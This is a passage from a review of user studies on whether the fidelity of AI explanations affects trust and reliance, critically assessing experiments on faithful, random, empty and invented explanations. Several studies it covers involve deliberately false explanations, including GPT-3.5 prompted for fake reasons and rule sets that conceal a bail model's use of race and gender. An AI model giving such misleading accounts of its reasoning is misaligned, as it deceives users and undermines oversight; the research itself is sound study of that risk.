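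Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but a correlation can't show that explanations increase trust. They do not report how many of the 90 studies randomly assigned explanations to participants. In studies where users rated both a system's explainability and their trust in it, people who liked the system would tend to rate both highly, so the two would correlate even if the explanations had no effect.

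The paper's reporting also raises doubts, since it gives the pooled correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with very different test statistics (17.1 and 7.7). It reports that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, but does not explain how those studies yielded correlations. A tally by Visser and colleagues gives some independent support for a weak positive relation. In the experiments they surveyed, explanations mostly had a moderately positive effect on trust and seldom a clearly negative one, though many results were mixed or inconclusive.

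Even if the average correlation is right, it doesn't measure whether users trusted the explanations that deserved trust. Atf and Lewis count 30 studies that used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 25 that used models simple enough to interpret directly, but they report no fidelity scores for any. A study with false explanations would contribute to the average in the same way as a study with true ones. A faithful explanation that exposed a faulty model, and so rightly reduced trust, would lower the correlation.

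Like Kästner, Langer and colleagues, Atf and Lewis would have designers aim for trustworthiness, since that is something designers can control.

### How often researchers study warranted trust

Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research on whether users trust AI appropriately, selecting 65 papers from 1,697 search results, mostly from 2012 to mid-2022. Only six of the papers used the term "warranted trust", compared with 16 that used "calibrated trust" and eight that used "appropriate reliance".

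Researchers disagree on what the term means. Besides the causal definition from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, the review quotes one that requires only that the user's view of the system's capabilities be accurate. Trust based on an attractive interface could meet this second definition if the system happened to be good.

Researchers have studied the underlying question more than the count of six suggests. About 40% of the papers compared users' reported trust with the system's capabilities, most often by changing the system's reliability and checking whether reported trust changed with it. In one such experiment, Chen and colleagues gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90% reliable. Another 26% or so used behaviour instead of self-reports, and about 20% used both. The rest had no user study that measured appropriate trust.

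If an experiment varies a system's reliability and users' trust rises and falls with it, that is good evidence that users respond to how well the system performs. It does not show whether they can tell a true explanation of the system's decisions from a false one, because a system can become less reliable while its explanations remain equally faithful.

Some researchers instead held reliability constant and compared it with users' ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that this works, because the system's appearance may also affect the ratings. A rating of 4 out of 5 also doesn't correspond to any obvious level of reliability.

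Most of this evidence comes from controlled experiments with simple tasks. About two-thirds of the user studies recruited people without relevant expertise, and a third measured trust only once. Only three were not controlled experiments, and they used interviews, design sessions and asking experts to think aloud. These methods can show what experts think of a system, but not whether its explanations are true.

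A study by Cech and Wagner, which Atf and Lewis describe, came closer to everyday use. Residents of a Vienna district helped create a tool that showed their individual carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated them, but their trust came largely from knowing that researchers, not a for-profit company, had made it. Atf and Lewis mention no test of whether the account matched the calculations. Researchers would have to run such a test and track users' trust in the same system to learn how fidelity affects trust in a deployed system.

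### Two recent studies with different results

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, studied explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings, such as those of a machine. It tries some settings, builds a statistical model of the results and uses that model to choose what to try next. The 213 participants adjusted settings such as the egg's mass and the altitude on a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg.

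Each participant first worked on three eggs with only the optimiser's recommended settings, then on three more with an explanation as well. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, and it showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. After each set of three eggs, participants completed TiA, whose total score ranges from 19 to 95.

| Format of explanation | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
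|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Bar chart | 60.2 | 62.8 |
| Text | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| All participants | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Trust rose with every format, and the formats did not differ significantly. The overall rise of 2.6 points was statistically significant but small, about a quarter of the standard deviation. The share of eggs that participants cooked perfectly rose much more, from 29% to 54%.

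The explanations may not have caused all of the increase in trust, because the eggs without explanations always came first. Participants had more practice by the time they saw an explanation, although Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit learning. Average familiarity scores rose from 2.1 to 2.4, as much as scores for trust in the system itself (3.1 to 3.4). Participants also saw how each egg turned out, so they may have trusted the system more because they were succeeding.

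Winikoff studied software agents that choose actions according to explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, while a contrastive one covers only why the agent chose that action over an alternative. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The contrastive explanation of why it did not fetch a colleague's card gives only two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

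The 104 participants in the final analysis read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone without explanations, and 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive ones. For full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were also less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

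The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Winikoff's study had only about 35 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the egg study. Its participants also only read about the systems, whereas participants in the egg study could use the explanations to do better at their cooking task.

Neither study tested whether trust depended on fidelity. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their explanations as true to the system and suggest that this may have influenced trust, but they had no comparison group that received less faithful explanations. Their explanations also gave useful advice about how to cook the egg. The same advice, worked out from the cooking formula and presented as the optimiser's reasons, would have helped participants just as much while giving a false account of the optimiser.

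In Winikoff's study, software derived both kinds of explanation from the same representation of the agent's goals and choices, and Winikoff then put them into English. The lower trust in systems with full explanations is therefore not evidence that those explanations were less true. They included more of what had led to the action, and Winikoff suggests that their length or complexity may have put people off. If the software had invented some of the reasons, researchers could not have detected this from the trust scores alone.

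## Experiments that change fidelity and record users' trust and choices

To test whether users respond to fidelity, an experimenter has to show them more and less faithful explanations of the same decisions. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did this with working classifiers. They checked the explanations' fidelity by computation, asked users how much they trusted the system, and recorded how often users changed their answers to match the system's. The experiment therefore directly tests whether high fidelity leads users to adopt a system's decisions.

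### Faithful and random highlights

The 327 participants imagined that they ran the social media pages of a company that targets 15- to 20-year-olds, and had to identify offensive tweets. Each participant first judged 15 tweets unaided, then judged the same tweets in a new order, with labels from an automatic system. The researchers described the second set to participants as "very similar" tweets. According to Papenmeier's master's thesis on the experiment, this wording was meant to free participants from the urge to repeat their earlier answers. After removing incomplete surveys and people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 286 valid cases.

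Each participant saw one of nine systems, which combined three classifiers with three kinds of explanation. The best classifier was a neural network that labelled 97% of test tweets correctly. The middle one counted words as evidence for or against the label "offensive", weighting them all equally, and was right 76% of the time. The worst was the same network trained on reversed labels, and it was right 3% of the time.

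Each explanation highlighted four words in a tweet, and the tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. For the neural networks, the faithful highlights came from L2X, a procedure that learns which words are most informative about a network's output. For the middle classifier, the researchers drew four words from those that counted towards its label. They also made random highlights by drawing any four words, and some participants saw the label without highlights.

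To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words and compared its label with the one it had given the whole tweet. The labels agreed 97 to 100% of the time for faithful highlights and 72 to 77% for random ones. Random highlights were less faithful but still carried some information, since four words out of 14 will sometimes include the decisive one.

This check covers sufficiency but not completeness. The highlights were correct, but they left out the evidence against the label. If four words all count towards "offensive", the middle classifier will label them offensive, even if many other words in the tweet counted against that label. Its score of 100% follows from how the researchers chose the words.

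The table shows average reported trust on Körber's 19-statement questionnaire and how often users switched to the classifier's label after first disagreeing with it.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
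| 97% | None | 3.0 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Reported trust depended mainly on accuracy. Every version of a more accurate classifier received a higher average trust rating than every version of a less accurate one. Users also rated the worst classifier as less predictable than the best (about 2 versus 3), although it gave the opposite label, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted it just as well.

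Fidelity affected reported trust only with the middle classifier, where random highlights lowered trust significantly and faithful ones did not. Random highlights also lowered users' sense that they understood this classifier, from 3.7 to 2.9. With the best classifier, trust was lower with highlights than without them, by the same amount for faithful and random highlights. Users never trusted a classifier more with faithful highlights than with no explanation.

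### Following a good classifier into error

When the best classifier was wrong and users had first been right, they switched to the wrong label at a rate of 0.36 with faithful highlights, 0.17 with random ones and 0.06 with none. Users who saw no highlights reported the most trust, even though they adopted the classifier's wrong labels least often.

Users who saw no highlights also chose better when to switch to the classifier's label. Among labels that users had first disagreed with, discrimination (the rate of switching to right labels minus the rate of switching to wrong ones) was 0.20 without highlights (0.26 minus 0.06), 0.02 with random highlights and −0.04 with faithful ones. Faithful highlights seem to have made users about as willing to accept the classifier's wrong labels as its right ones.

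A faithful highlight may have this effect because it points to the evidence that misled the classifier. If a harmless tweet contains a word that usually occurs in offensive ones, a faithful highlight draws the user's attention to that word, whereas a random one will often fall elsewhere. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people may follow a system without much thought but reflect on it when they fill in a questionnaire, which would explain why reported trust and behaviour differed.

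The evidence for the effect is limited, however. According to Papenmeier, the best classifier made at most one error in each set of 15 tweets, and the analysis left out users who had no error to follow. There were ten sets, so the three rates are based on at most ten tweets. Each group had about 32 people, so a rate of 0.36 represents at most about 11 people, 0.17 about five and 0.06 about two.

Papenmeier and colleagues tested the differences between all the conditions, and describe the difference between faithful highlights and no highlights as significant. They also say in their discussion that users followed the best classifier more often with faithful highlights than with random ones. This comparison isolates fidelity, but they do not call the difference significant. They describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable, and ask for further validation of the measure.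 Carelessness alone on the second reading is unlikely to explain the high rate, since users of the best classifier rarely (in 2 or 3% of cases) abandoned a right answer that the classifier had also given.

The effect disappears with the other classifiers, which made more errors and so provide more data on how often users followed wrong predictions. The middle classifier made three or four errors in each set of 15, and users followed its wrong predictions at nearly the same rate with faithful highlights, random ones and none. The paper nonetheless describes the version with faithful highlights as having the highest rate of observed trust. Users of the worst classifier could see up to 14 errors, and the rates again hardly differed.

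Fidelity may affect behaviour only when a system is right so often that users have stopped checking it. The result for the best classifier could also be due to chance, because it may reflect only a few tweets. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with an accurate classifier and many more tweets, so that each user saw several errors.

Random highlights had one apparent benefit. Users who had first made the same mistake as the middle classifier corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful highlights and 5% with no highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues count these corrections as mistrust, but the users were right to overrule the system. A nonsensical explanation may have prompted them to look again.

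The paper concludes that high-fidelity explanations cannot trick users into trusting a bad classifier. But the test was easy for users because the researchers used only tweets that all the original annotators had labeled the same way, so participants could see for themselves that the worst classifier was nearly always wrong. A loan officer, by contrast, can't check on the spot whether an applicant will repay, and may have little to rely on besides the explanation.

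Random highlights were also probably less plausible than faithful ones, because they would often fall on words such as "the" or "with". Users who trusted the middle classifier less may have reacted to how silly the highlights looked, without knowing how the classifier worked. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether users would accept highlights that look meaningful but are false.

### Telling users how faithful an explanation is

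In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues varied fidelity and plausibility separately. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors heat-maps over pictures of butterflies and chest X-rays. A map was "aligned" if it highlighted the part an expert would look at, such as the black spots on a male monarch butterfly's hindwings, and "unaligned" if it highlighted something irrelevant.

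Participants could not work out a map's fidelity from the picture, so the researchers gave it as a number called the F-score. The F-score is the share of slightly altered copies of the input on which the simple model behind the explanation exactly or closely matches the output of the model it explains. Participants learned how to read the score, then saw maps with very high scores, such as 0.95, and very low ones, such as 0.05.

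The researchers made up the models, the maps and the scores. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each picture involved a different model. After classifying a picture themselves, participants saw the map and its score, then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

The students counted as the experts on butterflies because they were taught to tell male monarchs from females, and the doctors were not. On the X-rays, which showed either pneumonia or air around a collapsed lung, the doctors were the experts. The table gives the average change in the recommendation score.

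| Participants | Effect of alignment, high F-score | Effect of alignment, low F-score | Effect of a high F-score, aligned map | Effect of a high F-score, unaligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

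Both groups received teaching for a further task, telling monarchs from a similar species, and both responded like experts. Alignment raised their scores by 0.95 to 1.63, while a high F-score changed them by −0.11 to 0.30.

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on fidelity and experts base theirs on alignment. The evidence about experts is strong for such a small study, since alignment had a significant effect in all eight comparisons. The evidence about laypeople is much weaker, because only one of their four fidelity effects was significant, the 0.80 for doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays hardly responded to the F-score. The largest fidelity effect in the study was among experts, namely doctors looking at aligned maps of X-rays, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for 36 tests.

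The experts' reliance on alignment was partly reasonable, because a faithful map showing that a model relied on an irrelevant part of the X-ray gives a doctor good grounds to reject the model. But a map with an F-score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so its alignment should hardly matter. Averaged over the four expert groups, alignment raised the score by 1.55 when the experts were told the F-score was high, and by 1.15, only about a quarter less, when they were told it was low.

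One doctor said that seeing the heat-map mattered more than any F-score, while a student who could not judge the lungs relied on the score. These comments fit the general pattern, but people who ignore the score in a short survey about imaginary models might take it more seriously if a hospital trained them to use it.

The researchers told participants the explanation's fidelity, so the experiment does not show that anyone can perceive it. Participants also judged the model rather than whether the explanation was true.

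### Rating explanations singly and side by side

People might notice a false explanation more easily if they could compare it with a better one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI assistants. The language model GPT-3.5 had suggested headlines for short extracts from articles. Some prompts asked it to explain its choice before or after giving the headline, while others asked for a "completely fake explanation" that differed from its actual logic.

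For each of two articles, participants rated 11 responses one at a time by how far they agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant". They then saw several responses side by side and ranked them by trustworthiness.

The single ratings did not differ significantly between types of response (p = 0.60 for trust), and the average was close to 4 out of 5 for every type. In the rankings, participants placed fake explanations significantly below ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reasons and only claimed that the assistant had thought deeply about the headline.

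Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may identify misleading replies when they can compare them but are poor at catching deception in a reply seen alone. The two results do differ, but this doesn't show that participants detected deception. The researchers did not measure the explanations' fidelity. The ordinary explanations may also have been false, as hint tests of other language models suggest, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these were not false. A model that has to invent a fake reason may produce a strange one, and participants who had to rank something last may have picked the explanation that made least sense.

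The single ratings are more relevant to everyday use, because people usually see only one response at a time. Participants saw the 11 responses one after another and could have compared them from memory, yet their ratings did not separate the fake explanations from the others.

### Low fidelity and visible instability

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues aimed to extend the tweet experiment to other kinds of explanation. They recruited 30 people through their own social networks and showed them a model that predicted school students' grades from ten facts, such as study time, absences and earlier failures. A chart from LIME or SHAP showed how much each fact mattered to the prediction.

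To set the level of fidelity, the researchers ranked the ten facts by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when someone shuffles the values of one feature. They adjusted some charts by hand to match this ranking (high fidelity) and changed the important facts substantially in others (low fidelity). In another condition, participants saw no chart.

Reported trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants also predicted the grades of new students, and the researchers measured the share of appropriate decisions. This share was higher with a chart than without one, but no higher with high-fidelity charts than with low-fidelity ones. This was true for both LIME and SHAP.

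Wang and colleagues call the share of appropriate decisions "behaviour-based trust", but it is closer to a test score. Someone may make a good prediction because the chart was useful or because they already knew that students with many absences tend to get poor grades, and neither reason shows that they trusted the chart.

The study found no difference between high and low fidelity, but this is only moderate evidence that there was none. With 30 people, it could have missed a modest effect. Permutation importance also describes the model as a whole, whereas each chart explained a single prediction, so adjusting a chart to match the overall ranking may have made it less faithful to that prediction. According to the paper, participants used the reference ranking along with the chart when making their predictions. If so, they could have seen that the low-fidelity charts did not match the ranking,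 and the ranking would have helped them do well despite those charts.

The same participants also saw explanations that differed in robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers twice made small changes to a student's details and showed charts that either stayed much the same or changed considerably. Participants made significantly better decisions with the stable charts, but their reported trust did not differ.

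Users can notice instability by looking at a series of charts, but they need to know something about the model to notice infidelity. But stability is a poor substitute for fidelity. The bank that sends "steady income and no earlier default" with every approval gives a perfectly stable explanation that leaves out the postcode.

### Whether users can perceive fidelity

A more direct approach is to ask people how faithful they think an explanation is. Aziz (2026) did this in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University, with eight participants and 100 examples of automated hate-speech detection. Each example had four versions: the label alone from a BERT classifier, an explanation by a GPT model working on its own, an explanation by a GPT model that had BERT's label, and an explanation by a GPT model that had both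 the label and SHAP scores for individual words. Participants gave each version three ratings, for a total of 9,600.

Participants' ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (below 0.03). Adding SHAP scores raised the ratings by about 0.17 on a five-point scale but did not help participants tell which explanations were faithful. Participants' trust when the classification was wrong was 96 to 98% of their trust when it was right.

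These figures are weak evidence because all 9,600 ratings come from eight people. A bigger problem is that Aziz defined actual faithfulness by the words that annotators had marked as the reason for a hate-speech label, which measures plausibility rather than fidelity. The thesis therefore can't show whether participants could detect fidelity, but its finding that trust barely fell when the system was wrong does not depend on this measure.

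Together, the experiments suggest that fidelity changes reported trust when users can see some sign of it, such as a number beside the explanation or highlights on words that obviously don't matter. In the study of school grades, users had no such sign, and the level of fidelity made no detectable difference to their reported trust. Users who had a sign did not always use it. The experts on X-rays and butterflies knew the F-score but still relied mainly on whether the map looked right.

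The evidence that fidelity changes behaviour is weaker still. The clearest case is the most accurate tweet classifier, whose users adopted more of its wrong labels when they saw faithful highlights, but this result is based on very few errors. It gives some support to the claim that high fidelity leads to adoption when a system is accurate and its occasional mistakes come with persuasive reasons. The claim does not hold in general, because the same kind of highlights had no such effect on users of the less accurate classifiers.

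None of these studies shows whether users can recognise that a plausible explanation is false of the model, because none compared equally plausible explanations whose fidelity had been computed. A researcher could apply the three-step test of warranted trust to explanations by taking tweets with several offensive words and highlighting either the words the classifier used or the ones it ignored. Both sets of highlights would look sensible, but only the first would be faithful.

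Users would then need a way to tell which was which. They could run the removal test themselves by deleting a highlighted word and seeing whether the label changed. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people reported substantially more trust with interactive counterfactual explanations, which show how a different input would change the decision, than with static ones. But the study did not compare levels of fidelity, so the higher trust does not show that anyone used the interaction to detect a false explanation.

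*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments on whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy and on the accuracy they observe in practice. A similar experiment on fidelity would give some users a tested fidelity score, let others try out changes to the input, and give a third group both. The experts who only read a low F-score largely kept relying on the explanation, and this experiment could show whether people stop when they find out for themselves that an explanation is false.

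## Experiments with empty or misleading explanations

If people trust an explanation that gives no information about how a system reached its decision, their trust must come from something other than fidelity. Psychologists had already studied how people respond when others give them empty reasons, and AI researchers borrowed their method.

### Empty reasons at a copying machine

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which told them nothing new. Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages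 to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (of 15 people) | 24% (of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (of 15) | 24% (of 25) |
| Real | 94% (of 16) | 42% (of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues conclude that people often respond out of habit to anything with the form of a request and a reason, and consider the content only when agreeing would take some effort.

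The small-favour groups were tiny, so the whole effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people. The advantage of a real reason for large favours was only a trend (p between 0.05 and 0.10). The researchers assigned the reasons at random, but the size of the favour depended partly on how many pages people had brought, so those asked for small and large favours may have differed in other ways.

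*Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that many later authors have cited the finding uncritically. Folkes used the same set-up in four studies, described in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, with 82 people, compliance did depend on what the experimenter told them.

People at the copying machine stood to lose a little time, but the experiment measured compliance, not trust. Someone can let a stranger go first without believing anything about the stranger. The empty reason was also true, as an empty explanation of an AI system's decision can be. For example, "the bank approved the loan because the score was high enough" can be true, but its fidelity is low because it leaves out what produced the score.

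### Empty reasons from an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty reasons also work when they come from software. They chose a low-risk task to match the small favour. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Everyone saw the same recommended meals, but ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw "real" ones. For instance, the empty explanation for requesting the mother's details was that they were "necessary for the algorithm", while the real one was that the algorithm used them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs.

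Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten who saw empty explanations agreed that the explanations made the algorithm more understandable, although the researchers had written them to add nothing that participants couldn't infer from the scenario.

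These answers concern trust in the app and its algorithm. The study also recorded whether participants chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, whereas four people in each of the other groups did. However, the empty text also promised that the recommended meal would produce the best result, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise, rather than the empty reason, may have persuaded them.

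Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group, so they ran no significance tests and describe their results as tentative. Participants were planning meals for a fictional person and had nothing at stake. The researchers also simulated the recommendations, so even the "real" explanations did not describe a working algorithm.

Other studies of empty explanations have had mixed results, according to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues found that they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Pias and colleagues, however, found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none.

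### Invented reasons

Unlike empty explanations, invented ones can describe in detail a decision process that never took place. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call an explanation "bogus" if it sounds plausible but has no basis in how the system works. Their 80 participants read the lyrics and heard short clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, and guessed whether each had finished first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half also saw a paragraph of reasons for each prediction. ChatGPT had written each paragraph around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, and had supplied reasons for both possible results of every song.

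The simulated AI was right only half the time in both groups. Participants who saw bogus explanations reported slightly more trust in it than those who saw only predictions (a median of −0.22 versus −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). But fewer of them switched to the AI's answer at least once (seven of 40, versus ten of 40). They were also more sceptical that it could predict the next winner.

None of these differences in trust or switching was statistically significant, and only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire. By chance, the group with explanations had spent longer on their first answers and got more of them right (70% compared with 63%), which may have made them less willing to switch. A leaderboard was the only incentive to do well. The study is therefore weak evidence for any effect on trust in the system, and it found no evidence that the invented reasons made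 people accept its decisions.

The study is more informative about whether people notice invented reasons. Some of the explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant remarked on this. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations' plausibility, two found them implausible, and one noticed that explanations of different songs contradicted each other. Five found them plausible but doubted that the AI had enough information to predict well. That doubt is a good reason to ignore the AI's predictions, but it would apply equally if the explanations were faithful.

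Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, found a much larger effect on decisions. They showed 50 people maps with several routes and the time each would take. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent's recommendation and explanation, and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer and the explanations gave no genuine reason to prefer it, yet 44 of the 50 changed their choice at least once.

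Explanations that made long general remarks about route planning, or compared the recommended route only with worse ones, changed people's choices over 43% of the time. Explanations that used formulas did so 15% of the time, and flattering ones 18%. An agent that gave no reasons for its recommendation changed people's choices 10.7% of the time, but it also listed the routes in order of speed, which made it easier for participants to see that the recommendation was poor. The list may account for much of the difference between this agent and the more persuasive ones.

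Participants received a flat £5 and didn't have to drive anywhere, so they lost nothing by choosing a longer route. This may be one reason why they changed their minds more readily than the people judging songs, whose answers were scored. Changing routes shows that they accepted the decision, but they may not have believed the explanation.

### Satisfaction and learning

In two experiments, Shymanski, Brue and Sen compared what people thought of explanations with what they learned from them. The first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), used chess puzzles. Online workers practised finding moves that attack two pieces at once (a fork) or trap one piece in front of another (a pin). When they chose a wrong move, an AI assistant recommended the best one and gave an empty explanation, an "actionable" one or none. For one puzzle, the empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous",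 and the actionable one was that the pawn forked the king and rook. Everyone had the same puzzles and recommended moves, and then took a test without help.

The second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had the same three groups but a less familiar subject. Its 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pensions to receive the most money. After each practice problem, everyone saw the best answer. Those given actionable explanations also saw, for example, that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Participants in both experiments earned a bonus for doing well on the test, so they had a reason to pay attention.

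| Explanations during practice | Chess test score (higher is better) | Average pension error in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 0.129 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better than people who had seen empty ones. Their advantage over people who had seen no explanations was not significant in chess. In the pension study, it was significant for the bonuses they earned but not for the size of their errors.

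People's ratings did not reflect these differences in learning. In the pension study, participants were about as satisfied with an assistant that gave empty explanations as with one that gave actionable ones, and a statistical test indicated that any difference was less than half a point on a seven-point scale. In the chess study, satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the three groups. The chess paper's data do not support the claim in its abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, and the paper acknowledges this in its discussion section. Empty explanations did not increase satisfaction in the pension study either.

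Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations annoyed the chess players because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared. In the pension study, people who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice session and rated the explanations as more helpful. They answered the survey after seeing their errors and bonuses, so they may have been judging their own results.

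The chess result is less secure than the pension result. The researchers discarded nearly half of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, which left 208 attempts by 70 people. They seem to have counted each attempt as a separate observation. If so, their tests overstate the evidence, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The pension study used one average per person and had equal groups of 63.

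Neither experiment measured trust. Satisfaction with the assistant was the closest measure of an attitude towards the system, while the test measured how well people could do the task alone. Actionable explanations are also not necessarily faithful. An explanation that a pawn forks a king and rook describes the chessboard, but a chess program may have found the move by calculating many possible continuations without any concept of a fork. The pension explanations are closer to being faithful because the researchers wrote them to reflect the calculator that produced the right answers.

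### Attention and cost

An explanation without real content can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier with explanations that did or did not make sense to humans. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense. This effect on trust, or at least on beliefs about the system's performance, was in the opposite direction from the one in the nutrition study. Papenmeier's experiment with random highlights on tweets likewise led to the conclusion that nonsensical explanations can harm trust.

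The difference is probably whether people can see that something is wrong. A highlight on an irrelevant part of a picture conflicts with what the viewer expects, whereas "This move is the most advantageous" doesn't conflict with anything. Readers have to ask what the sentence adds before they realise that it adds nothing. They have little reason to ask when accepting it only means waiting a minute at a copying machine or choosing an unwanted salad for a mother in a hypothetical scenario.

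Higher stakes should therefore weaken the effect of empty explanations, as they did at the copying machine. The studies of chess and pensions fit this, since participants could earn a bonus and empty explanations did not increase their satisfaction. But neither study included a group without a bonus, and people who are dissatisfied with an explanation might still follow the advice.

None of these AI experiments varied the stakes while keeping the explanations the same. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues planned to compare explanations of a diagnosis with explanations of a routine health check, but dropped the health check because most people in a pilot study considered both high-stakes. The direct evidence that empty reasons have no effect when a request is demanding comes from the 74 people whom Langer and colleagues asked for a large favour. It would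 be risky to assume from this that doctors or judges are safe from empty explanations, especially if they have to read hundreds of them.

### One model, three explanations

Attention also can't reveal a fault that the explanation doesn't show. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students, whom they describe as domain experts, which facts such a model should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

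In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, all sets of rules that gave nearly the same predictions as the model but used different facts. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
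| Rules citing race, gender and the two relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules citing none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules citing the two relevant facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same throughout, and the three explanations matched its predictions almost equally well but cited different facts. The students' written comments indicate that they decided whether to trust the model mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the cleaner rules still trusted the model.

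These explanations have high fidelity only in the sense that their rules' outputs match the model's. The cleaner rules could match the model because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender, just as income and a clean record could stand in for the postcode in the loan example. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses one will match a model that uses the other in every case, but it will misstate which feature the model used.

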